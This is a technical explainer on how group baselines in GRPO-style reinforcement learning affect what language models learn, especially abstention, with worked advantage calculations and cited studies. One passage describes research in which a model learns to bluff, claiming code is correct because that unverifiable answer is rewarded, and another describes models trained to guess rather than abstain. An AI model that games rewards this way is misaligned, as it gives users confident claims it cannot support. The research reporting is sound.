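# How the choice of comparison group shapes what reinforcement learning reinforces in language models

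## What is a comparison group, and how does it decide what gets reinforced?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This usually happens late in training, after the model has gained its knowledge from pretraining on a large body of text and learned the expected form of an answer from fine-tuning on examples.

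A score alone does not determine whether an answer should be reinforced. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of an answer that scores 0.7, which may be excellent for a very hard question and poor for a simple one. Many current methods therefore sample several answers and reinforce those that score above the average. The comparison group is the set of answers used to compute this average. The same answer can score above one group's average and below another's, so the choice of group partly determines what the model learns. An answer such as "I don't know" is especially sensitive to that choice, because graders that give it its own score usually place it between a wrong answer and a right one.

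### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A complete answer sampled during training is called a rollout. The trainer typically collects several rollouts for each prompt in a batch.

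A grader then gives each rollout a reward, usually a single number. For math problems, the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code it may run tests.

The algorithm turns these rewards into a change in the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that fix its probabilities. The usual way to do so is a policy-gradient method ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training). Leaving aside some stabilizing terms, the update has this form:

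change in parameters ∝ average over rollouts of (advantage × gradient of the rollout's log-probability)

A rollout's gradient is the direction in which a small parameter change raises that rollout's probability fastest. The advantage is a signed weight on this gradient. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the gradient, making the rollout more likely, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The larger the advantage in either direction, the more the rollout affects the update. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the algorithms in use share this loop and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantages and keep the update stable.

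Methods that compare whole rollouts give every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model reasons for a page and then writes "I don't know", the update pushes the probability of the reasoning and the admission in the same direction. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one question can change its behavior on others. After each update, the trainer samples new rollouts from the updated model, so the next groups contain more of whatever the update made more likely.

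### Baselines and the GRPO formula

The baseline is the number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. If every reward were positive and the baseline were zero, the algorithm would push up the probability of every rollout it sampled, and the model would learn only from differences in the strength of those pushes. Subtracting a typical reward gives better rollouts a positive value and worse ones a negative value, which makes the update less noisy. The subtraction does not change the average update over many samples, as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout whose reward is being adjusted.

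An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a critic, a second neural network that learns to predict the reward. The critic is typically about as large as the language model, so it uses a lot of memory, and its predictions can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic by sampling a group of answers to the same question and using their average reward as the baseline.

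For a group of G rollouts, write Rᵢ for the reward of rollout i, μ for the average of the group's rewards, and σ for their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from μ). GRPO uses the standardized advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

A common variant stops after the subtraction, which gives the mean-centered advantage:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed the mean-centered version, called Dr. GRPO, on the ground that dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) treats eight as the common choice. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used four to train a model to predict the results of gene experiments. GRPO also limits how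 far one update can move a token's probability and can penalize drift from an earlier version of the model, but neither determines which rollouts have a positive advantage.

A rollout's own reward counts toward μ, so each rollout is partly its own competitor. This turns out to be harmless. Bay and Yearick prove that Rᵢ − μ equals (G − 1)/G times the gap between Rᵢ and the average of the other rollouts. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8 for all of them, and a slightly larger step size cancels it. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group is silent: it contributes nothing to the update. (Trainers add a tiny constant to σ so that the standardized formula does not divide by zero.)

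### Where the group can come from

GRPO's choice of group is only one of several:

- Same prompt: the trainer judges each rollout against other answers to the identical question, which holds the question's difficulty fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as wholly a matter of how a completion compares with its peers from that prompt.
- Whole batch: the group is every rollout that the trainer collected for one update, so an answer about a chemical formula competes with answers about history.
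- Same task type: arithmetic answers compete with arithmetic answers, and medical ones with medical ones.
- Same difficulty band: the group joins prompts with a similar success rate, meaning the probability that the current model earns the reward on them.
- The model's own past results: a running average of earlier rewards serves as the baseline, so a single new rollout is enough.
- A chosen reference answer: the score of one rival, such as a human-written solution or another model's answer, takes the place of the average.

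The average and the standard deviation can come from different sets. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reinforcement learning usually normalizes over an entire batch, whereas GRPO normalizes per question. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks for reasoning models, compares the two methods and attributes much of their difference in performance to the standard deviation.

### Abstention, refusal, hedge and bluff

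Abstention and refusal can look alike because the model declines to answer in both cases. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by why the model declines in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for instance because it does not know a fact or the question rests on a false premise. It refuses when the request is harmful or disallowed, even though it could comply.

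Models usually abstain rarely before reinforcement learning. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, prompted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models, to answer or to abstain when uncertain, and they abstained between 0.3% and 32.5% of the time across four question sets. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to developers optimizing models for tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise the score. When Gao and colleagues used the same kind of grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, both models stopped abstaining on all four sets. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that fine-tuning models for reasoning worsened their abstention by 24% on average. But when Gao and colleagues trained the Qwen model with a penalty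 for wrong answers and none for abstaining, it abstained on 83% of the questions in NaturalQuestions, a set of factual queries.

Refusals are a minority of answers overall because most prompts are harmless. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-4B refused no benign requests on sensitive topics. The original model already refused 93.8% of harmful requests, so compliance is rare in a group of answers to a harmful prompt.

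A hedge is an answer that states uncertainty, with words such as "probably" or with a probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that hedging words are frequent in model output but track the model's certainty poorly. Though hedging is frequent, any particular degree of confidence is in the minority. When Bereket and Leskovec asked their model for a percentage between 1 and 99, every answer short of near-certainty was a hedge of some kind, but 70% was only one of 99 possible values.

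A bluff is a confident claim that the model cannot support but that is rewarded anyway, so a wrong guess that the grader catches is not a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model that must say whether a computer program is correct. If it answers that the program has a bug, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm that input. If it answers that the program is correct, no test can fully confirm the claim, so if this verdict is rewarded without a check, it is also rewarded when the program is broken. In their main task, deciding whether a statement follows from given rules, bluffs were scarce at first. After fine-tuning on matched pairs of problems, the two starting models gave the honest verdict on about 94% and 99% of the problems where a bluff was possible. But on one faulty program printed in full in the paper,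 the fine-tuned coding model's preferred answer is the bluff.

Minority status matters because of how the averaging works. Suppose a behavior makes up a share f of a group and earns reward r, while the other rollouts earn m on average. The group's mean is then f·r + (1 − f)·m, and the behavior's mean-centered advantage comes to

(1 − f)(r − m)

If one rollout in a group of eight behaves differently from the rest, it receives 7/8 of the difference between its reward and the average of the others, while each of the other seven receives, on average, 1/8 of that difference with the opposite sign. A behavior that doesn't appear in the group receives no advantage. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama abstained on 6% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. If that were its chance of abstaining on every question, about 61% of groups of eight would contain no abstention to reinforce or discourage.

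### One reward, two advantages

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models to admit ignorance, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. On the hard question, it gives one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. On the easy one, it gives seven right answers and one abstention.

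The rewards on the hard question add up to −4, so the group mean is −0.5. The squared distances from that mean are 2.25 for the right answer and 0.25 for each of the other seven rollouts. These sum to 4, so the standard deviation is √(4/8), or about 0.71. On the easy question the mean is 7/8, or 0.875, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.33.

| Question | Answer | Rollouts | Reward | Mean-centered advantage | Standardized advantage |
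|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Right | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.12 |
| Hard | "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.71 |
| Hard | Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Easy | Right | 7 | +1 | +0.125 | +0.38 |
| Easy | "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

All three abstentions earn a reward of zero, but training makes abstaining more likely on the hard question, where the typical rollout is wrong, and less likely on the easy one, where the typical rollout is right. A designer would probably want this difference, which comes entirely from comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

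With these rewards, the mean-centered advantage of an abstention is the number of wrong answers minus the number of right ones, divided by the group size, so it is positive only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The hard question's group includes a right answer, but its abstentions still have a positive advantage. Wei and colleagues are therefore too broad when they say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer penalizes abstaining. Their statement may still describe the overall trend in their training runs, since the share of abstentions in such groups did fall.

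The two formulas give the same signs throughout the table but weight the two questions differently. Suppose the model treats "I don't know" as a general habit, so that a push on one question carries over in full to the other. With mean-centered advantages, the two abstentions on the hard question contribute +1 together and the one on the easy question contributes −0.875, which leaves a slight net push toward abstaining. With standardized advantages, the sum is about −1.23, a clear push away from abstaining, because the nearly unanimous easy group has a small spread and dividing by it enlarges that group's advantages. Full carry-over is an extreme assumption, but something close to it can occur. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the carry-over in one of their logic models before reinforcement learning began, and found that an update on one class of problems would move the model's verdict on the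 other class about as much as on the same class.

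## If a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, why does the group matter?

In the two-question example, "I don't know" earned the same reward on both questions but got a positive advantage on one and a negative advantage on the other. By a basic theorem of policy-gradient methods, however, the choice of baseline does not change the average update, so the different signs alone don't show that the group decides whether the model learns to abstain. The group can matter only where training breaks the theorem's assumptions, or by changing something other than the average update.

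### The theorem and its proof

Fix a prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y. Let b be any number chosen without looking at y. Subtracting b from the reward adds −b × ∇log π(y) to the update, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Averaged over the answers the model might give, this extra term is −b times

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

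The first step holds because the gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y). The last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Since this total is fixed, rewarding every answer equally produces no update on average.

The baseline can therefore be a constant, a running average of past rewards or the mean of a batch, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues give a version for single tokens, in which the baseline may use any information that is independent of the next token given the text so far. This includes a reference solution and the other rollouts in the group and their rewards, but not the rollout's own reward.

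GRPO's group mean includes that reward, so strictly speaking it violates the condition. A method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids the problem by using the average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, bᵢ. Because the group's rewards add up to Gμ = Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, the two methods' advantages differ only by the factor given earlier:

Rᵢ − μ = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

The model samples the other rollouts independently, so bᵢ meets the condition, and RLOO's average update is the true gradient of the expected reward. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives an average update in the same direction, but slightly smaller.

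*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses this result to sort training methods. It writes the advantage as c(p) × (r − b), where r is a reward of 0 or 1, p is the success rate and b is the baseline. The factor c determines how much each prompt counts, and therefore what training maximizes. Methods that differ only in b, including RLOO, Dr. GRPO, a constant baseline and no baseline, maximize the same thing.

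### The two questions with one shared mean

In the two-question example, the hard question's rewards add up to −4 and the easy question's to +7, so the whole-batch mean across all sixteen rollouts is 3/16, or 0.1875.

| Question | Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the question's own mean | Advantage with the whole-batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Right | 1 | +1.5 | +0.8125 |
| Hard | "I don't know" | 2 | +0.5 | −0.1875 |
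| Hard | Wrong | 5 | −0.5 | −1.1875 |
| Easy | Right | 7 | +0.125 | +0.8125 |
| Easy | "I don't know" | 1 | −0.875 | −0.1875 |

Abstaining on the hard question now has a negative advantage. But the advantage of every answer to that question has dropped by the same 0.6875, which more than doubles the push against wrong answers. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability taken from wrong answers moves to other responses, including abstaining.

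A toy model shows that the compensation is exact. Suppose the model has three possible answers to the hard question, each with an adjustable score, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (the formula that language models use for tokens). Suppose also that its true probabilities match the sample: 1/8 for right, 2/8 for "I don't know" and 5/8 for wrong. A sampled abstention with advantage A then moves the abstention score by A × (1 − 2/8), while any other sampled answer moves it by −A × 2/8. Over the eight rollouts, the pushes on the abstention score are:

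| Source of the push | With the question's own mean | With the whole-batch mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions | +0.750 | −0.281 |
| Five wrong answers | +0.625 | +1.484 |
| One right answer | −0.375 | −0.203 |
| Total | +1.000 | +1.000 |

Abstaining becomes more likely by the same amount in both cases. In this toy model, the average push on an answer depends on its reward minus the model's average reward on the question. Here that is 0 − (−0.5), and the baseline does not enter into it. (Over repeated samples, the whole-batch mean gives a step about 7% longer, because the factor (G − 1)/G is 15/16 instead of 7/8.)

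A negative advantage on one abstention is therefore weak evidence that training suppresses abstaining. If advantages are logged by type of answer, changing the baseline can flip their sign even though the model learns the same thing on average. Comparing how often the model abstains on the same prompts before and after training gives better evidence.

### Where the theorem fails

The proof applies when a baseline is subtracted from a fixed reward and the current model has just sampled the answer. Many training methods don't meet all of these conditions.

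One way the group can change the average update is through a scale factor that depends on the group, such as the spread σ. Bay and Yearick identify division by σ as the only step in GRPO's advantage formula that changes the objective.

The proof also fails when an answer's update is scaled by a factor that depends on its own length. GRPO's original formula divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so the baseline no longer affects all answers equally. With a reward of 0 and a baseline of 0.5, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.005, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets only −0.0005. This smaller penalty per token fits the finding in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. A bare "I don't know" is very short, so each of its tokens gets a relatively large weight, whether its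 advantage is positive or negative.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more groups to replace them. When the baseline is each group's own mean, these groups contribute nothing to the update, so filtering them out changes only the size of the step. With any other baseline, filtering them out changes how much different prompts count.

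Suppose a model answers a question correctly a tenth of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers are sampled in groups of two. The filter keeps only groups with one right and one wrong answer, so half the answers it keeps are right, compared with a tenth of all answers. If a single score, the log-odds of being right, controls the model's answer, a kept group raises that score by 0.9 with a baseline of 0, by 0.5 with the group's own mean as the baseline, and by 0.1 with a baseline of 1. Without the filter, baselines of 0 and 1 both raise it by 0.18 per group on average.

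The theorem also does not cover rewards that depend on the rest of the group, as when a trainer without an answer key rewards whichever answer is most common. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way ended up answering 0 to unrelated science problems.

Repeated updates on the same batch cause a different problem. After the first update, the answers come from an older version of the model, and the average of ∇log π(y) over them is no longer zero. Moving along this average makes the current model imitate the older one. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that, without a correction for the age of the samples, lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times this average to the update. They consider the imitation useful because it keeps the model near answers for which it has data.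 *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a less favorable account, in which a baseline stabilizes training on old samples by giving bad answers less weight, which limits how much the model can learn from them.

PPO and GRPO correct for the age of the samples by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This weighting would restore the theorem if it were applied to whole answers and without limits. But both methods clip the ratio to keep training stable. With a typical setting of 0.2, training stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once its ratio passes 1.2, and stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8.

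The sign of the advantage therefore determines whether clipping limits increases or decreases in a response's probability, and the baseline helps determine the sign. In the example, clipping would limit increases in the probability of the hard question's abstentions if the baseline were the question's own mean, and decreases if it were the whole-batch mean. The change of sign doesn't affect the average first update, but it can affect later updates on the same batch.

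### Noise and carry-over between prompts

Even where the theorem holds, each update is computed from a few sampled answers, so the baseline's contributions rarely cancel exactly as they do in the average. A good baseline keeps the resulting noise small, which can speed up learning considerably. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a critic that was given information hidden from the model, in a setup where the extra information could help only by reducing noise. In Sudoku, the critic was given the solved grid while the model filled in one cell at a time. The model earned more reward than with an ordinary critic or a group mean, and the gain over the ordinary critic was the largest in their four experiments.

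Two baselines that produce equally noisy updates can still lead a learner to different choices. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few options ("arms") and receives a reward. Their three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared one baseline above the value that minimizes noise with one below it, chosen so that the average update and the amount of noise were the same for both. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs found the best arm. With the lower one, some runs settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7.

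A low baseline gives nearly every sampled choice a positive advantage. Whatever the learner tries first becomes more likely, so it tries that again and reinforces it further. A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat its recent choices, so it keeps trying others. In a simpler test with two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the arm with reward 0, depending on the step size.

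These figures come from natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps on rarely chosen arms and gets stuck more easily. Chung and colleagues saw similar early commitment with the ordinary policy gradient, but also proved a convergence result in that method's favor. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites evidence that baselines may matter more for curbing early commitment than for reducing noise.

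This kind of noise especially affects rare answers. In a softmax, an update changes an answer's logit even when the answer does not appear in the group. The change is minus the answer's probability times the sum of the group's advantages. When each question uses its own mean, that sum is zero and the logit does not change. With the whole-batch mean, the hard question's advantages add up to −5.5 and the easy question's to +5.5, so answers missing from the hard question's group become slightly more likely and answers missing from the easy question's group become slightly less likely. Over many samples, the updates in which a rare answer does appear cancel this drift, but a rare enough answer may never appear during training.

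Decugis and colleagues argue that the usual optimizer, Adam, makes the drift worse. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a tiny gradient can produce a normal-sized step. In their experiments, giving successes extra weight lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible tokens, and giving failures extra weight raised the entropy. The reweighting also changed the objective, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of the baseline.

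Changing the baseline also leaves the average carry-over between prompts unchanged, because the theorem covers every parameter, including those that all prompts share. Suppose again that both questions share a single score for "I don't know". With the whole-batch mean, the three abstentions have advantages that add up to −0.5625, which alone would push the model away from abstaining. Including the indirect pushes from the other thirteen answers brings the total to +0.125, the same slight push toward abstaining as when each question uses its own mean.

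Because of carry-over, we cannot predict how the model's behavior on a prompt will change from the advantages on that prompt alone. When Decugis and colleagues trained a model on software tasks, its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the tasks it practiced and from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never seen. Most of the improvement on any one task therefore came from training on others.

### Two tests of the theorem

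Rahman and colleagues tested the theorem by replacing GRPO's group mean with a constant. They trained models on science questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a baseline of 0, wrong answers have an advantage of zero, so the model learns only from its right answers, while with a baseline of 1 it learns only from its wrong ones.

These sound like very different ways to learn, but on average they are the same. Splitting the sum in the proof into right and wrong answers gives

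p × (average gradient of right answers) + (1 − p) × (average gradient of wrong answers) = 0

so pushing right answers up and pushing wrong answers down move the model in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues sampled fresh answers for every update, which avoids clipping, and removed the division by length. With either 8 or 1,024 training questions, both constants gave about the same accuracy as standard GRPO when the model had one attempt at each question.

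This supports the theorem for accuracy under conditions close to those it assumes. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviors, which can change a good deal without moving average accuracy. Rahman and colleagues note that Zhu and colleagues did find an advantage in learning only from failures, mainly in the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. That chance depends more on the variety of a model's answers than average accuracy does.

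Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, with four algorithms. When the reward has nothing to do with the answer, the true gradient is zero, so performance should stay flat on average. It did stay flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method based on regression, but it changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another.

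Opposite results in different runs could be amplified noise. The second experiment, a bandit with two arms that were equally good on average, gives stronger evidence of a systematic bias. The plain policy gradient favored neither arm, while GRPO drifted toward whichever arm was more likely at the start. Language models usually start out less likely to abstain than to answer, so a similar drift would make abstention rarer even if the rewards favored neither.

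Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalization. Normalization alone is an unlikely cause, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the standardized advantage still averages zero under coin-flip rewards. Clipping could favor likely answers because its limit is proportional to a token's current probability. With a limit of 1.2 times that probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 5% only to 6%. Shao and colleagues (2025) use this asymmetry in *Spurious Rewards* to explain why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

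Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation of the higher scores. When they trained the same model on random rewards, it often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. But they did find that the model's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They also calculate that noise can change entropy without clipping, even though the average update is zero. For a model with two possible answers, random rewards should on average lower entropy if the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. The effect is roughly inversely proportional to group size. A model that abstains 6% of the time answers 94% of the time, so unclipped noise should raise its entropy. If random rewards reduced its abstentions, clipping would be the likelier cause.

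## How does grouping by prompt weight easy and hard questions?

In GRPO's advantage formula, only dividing by the group's spread changes what training maximizes. The spread depends on how often the model answers correctly, so dividing by it changes how much easy and hard questions count.

### The size of a GRPO step

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and k of the G answers in a group are right. The group's mean is k/G and its standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The standardized advantage then takes only two values, which Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, write as

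right answer: √((G − k)/k)  wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

When one of eight answers is right, it gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. When four of the eight are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

Now write s₊ for the average gradient of the right answers' log-probabilities and s₋ for that of the wrong ones. The k right answers have a total weight of k × √((G − k)/k) = √(k(G − k)), and the wrong answers have the same total with a minus sign. Dividing by G to average over the group gives the identity that Bay and Yearick prove:

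GRPO step = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

The contrast in parentheses sets the direction of the step, toward right answers and away from wrong ones, and σ scales it. The mean-centered step, which Dr. GRPO uses, is proportional to σ², so dividing by σ leaves a step proportional to σ.

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO multiplier (σ) | Dr. GRPO multiplier (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
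| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Under both methods, an evenly split group has the largest multiplier. A group with a single right answer gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. Critics who say that GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions mean extra compared with Dr. GRPO.

### From average accuracy to an arcsine

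Averaged over many groups, the mean-centered step follows the gradient of the success rate p, so Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate across questions. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO follows the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). That is the gradient of a different function, 2 arcsin √p, as the chain rule shows:

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

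Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The derivative is the weight GRPO puts on a small improvement in a question's success rate. This weight is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.10 to GRPO's objective, raising it from 5% to 10% adds 0.19, and raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.45.

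*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* named this effect "question-level difficulty bias" in March 2025. "Bias" here means a departure from average accuracy as the objective. Using a single spread for the whole batch would avoid it by scaling every question alike. A model that solves every question maximizes both average accuracy and the arcsine objective, so the two conflict only when improving on one question means doing worse on another, or when training stops early. A developer who cares most about rare successes on hard problems might prefer the arcsine objective.

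The figure of 4.6 also assumes very large groups. In a small group, the model often gets no right answers to a hard question, which makes the step zero. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight answers per group, a question with a 5% success rate gets only 54% of its large-group step, compared with 93% for a question at 50%. That lowers the two weights to about 2.5 and 1.9, so the hard question's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.3. As p approaches zero, the weight levels off at √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight, instead of growing without limit.

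Dividing by σ also makes less difference in small groups when the success rates come from real data. Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 math problems, each with a success rate measured from 64 answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total gradient would come from problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. For very large groups, the share was 13.9% without division by σ and 24.7% with it. They then simulated training with groups of eight answers on 6,000 questions with success rates drawn from Big-Math, and the share was 14.3% without division and 17.0% with it.

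In that simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions to 99%, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Some of this lead may come from GRPO taking larger steps on every question at the same learning rate, since σ is at least twice σ². The simulation also gave each question one separate parameter, so training on one question could not affect the success rate on another.

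### Silent groups and DAPO's filter

A group is silent if all its answers are right, which has probability p^G, or all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^G. The total is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight, the chance that the answers are all right or all wrong is 0.8% at a success rate of 50% but 66% at 5%. Across Big-Math, the formula gives 59% of such groups with four answers per question, 44% with eight and 17% with 64. Bay and Yearick checked the 44% figure by drawing groups of eight from the recorded answers, and found 43%. Larger groups cannot help with the 11.2% of problems that Llama solved either every time or never.

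The wording of the prompt can leave most groups with no learning signal. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups of eight would contain only wrong answers. Three worked examples raised its accuracy to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to contain both right and wrong answers.

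When all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model can learn only from other parts of the training objective, such as a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it could not solve. The reward stayed at zero, but the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur less of the penalty.

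*DAPO* (2025) replaces silent groups with newly sampled ones. It argues that as training goes on, the model answers more questions correctly every time, which leaves fewer useful groups in each batch and makes the updates noisier. With the replacements, the model reached the same performance in fewer steps. DAPO also learned fastest in Bay and Yearick's simulation, but it had to sample 3.5 times as many answers.

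Training tilts toward questions of middling difficulty because very hard and very easy questions mostly produce groups that contribute nothing to learning, whether or not DAPO's filter discards them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes the tilt to the filter, but its remedy addresses the actual cause by drawing more answers for harder questions, so that more of their groups contain a right one.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard questions the filter greatly increases the average penalty on a wrong answer and barely changes the average credit for a right one. It concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of strengthening the right ones, but this doesn't follow from the averages. With a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, nearly every right answer shares its group with a wrong one, so the filter removes almost no right answers.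 It removes 48% of the wrong answers, but these all had an advantage of zero, so the average penalty rises only because they are no longer counted. The advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so the total credit for right answers still equals the total penalty on wrong ones.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the model did worse with the filter than without it. The paper suggests this happened because the filter may remove all the correct answers to a hard question and leave only inferior ones. This does not fit DAPO's published rule, which keeps or drops whole groups and keeps only those with at least one right answer. The result may still be sound, but its cause is unclear.

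### Credit and blame in the groups that remain

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate criticism that applies even without division by σ. If the trainer knew a question's success rate p, an answer with reward r would have an advantage of r − p, but the trainer has to estimate p from the group's mean reward. This estimate is right on average over all groups, but only groups with both right and wrong answers lead to an update. Among those groups, the mean is too high on average for hard questions, because at least one answer must be right, and too low for easy questions, because at least one must be wrong.

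When a question has a success rate of 10% and answers are sampled in groups of eight, some groups have no effect on training because their answers are all right or all wrong. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 17.6%. If K is the number of right answers among the other seven, which averages 0.7, a right answer has an advantage of (7 − K)/8, or 0.79 on average. Its group almost always affects training, because the other seven are almost never all right. A wrong answer has an advantage of −K/8, which averages −0.09 over all groups. But K is zero 48% of the time, and those groups have no effect. Without them, the wrong answer's average advantage is −0.17.

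| Answer to a question with p = 0.1 | Advantage if p were known | Average in groups that are not silent | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The pattern reverses at a success rate of 90%, where a wrong answer gets −0.79 instead of −0.90 and a right one gets +0.17 instead of +0.10. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that right answers to hard questions get too little credit and wrong answers to easy questions get too little blame. They argue the model will learn too little from hard questions and exploit easy ones too much.

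The calculation supports the inequality more than the worry. The shortfall from 0.90 to 0.79 is the harmless factor of 7/8 described earlier. With groups of eight, right answers lose about 12% of their credit at every success rate below one half, so the loss hardly depends on difficulty. RLOO's baseline would remove almost all of it. Leaving out silent groups instead makes the blame for wrong answers to hard questions and the credit for right answers to easy ones too large. Even this excess disappears from the total update, because the answers in silent groups contribute zero. The last column of the table is 7/8 of the first in both rows.

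Yang and colleagues themselves state that the estimate is unbiased when silent groups are included. Their criticism is thus compatible with the one in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, although they seem to say that hard questions get too little weight and that paper seems to say they get too much. For a lone right answer in a group of eight, again with a success rate of 10%, dividing by σ raises the advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. Dr. GRPO removes this difference in scale. But if the trainer knew the true mean and spread, the standardized advantage would be 0.9/0.3 = 3.0, so 2.65 is also an underestimate. The first comparison is between two objectives, and the second is between an estimate and its target under one objective. Dr. GRPO doesn't close the gap between estimate and target, and Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by σ doesn't either.

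### Reweighting by past results

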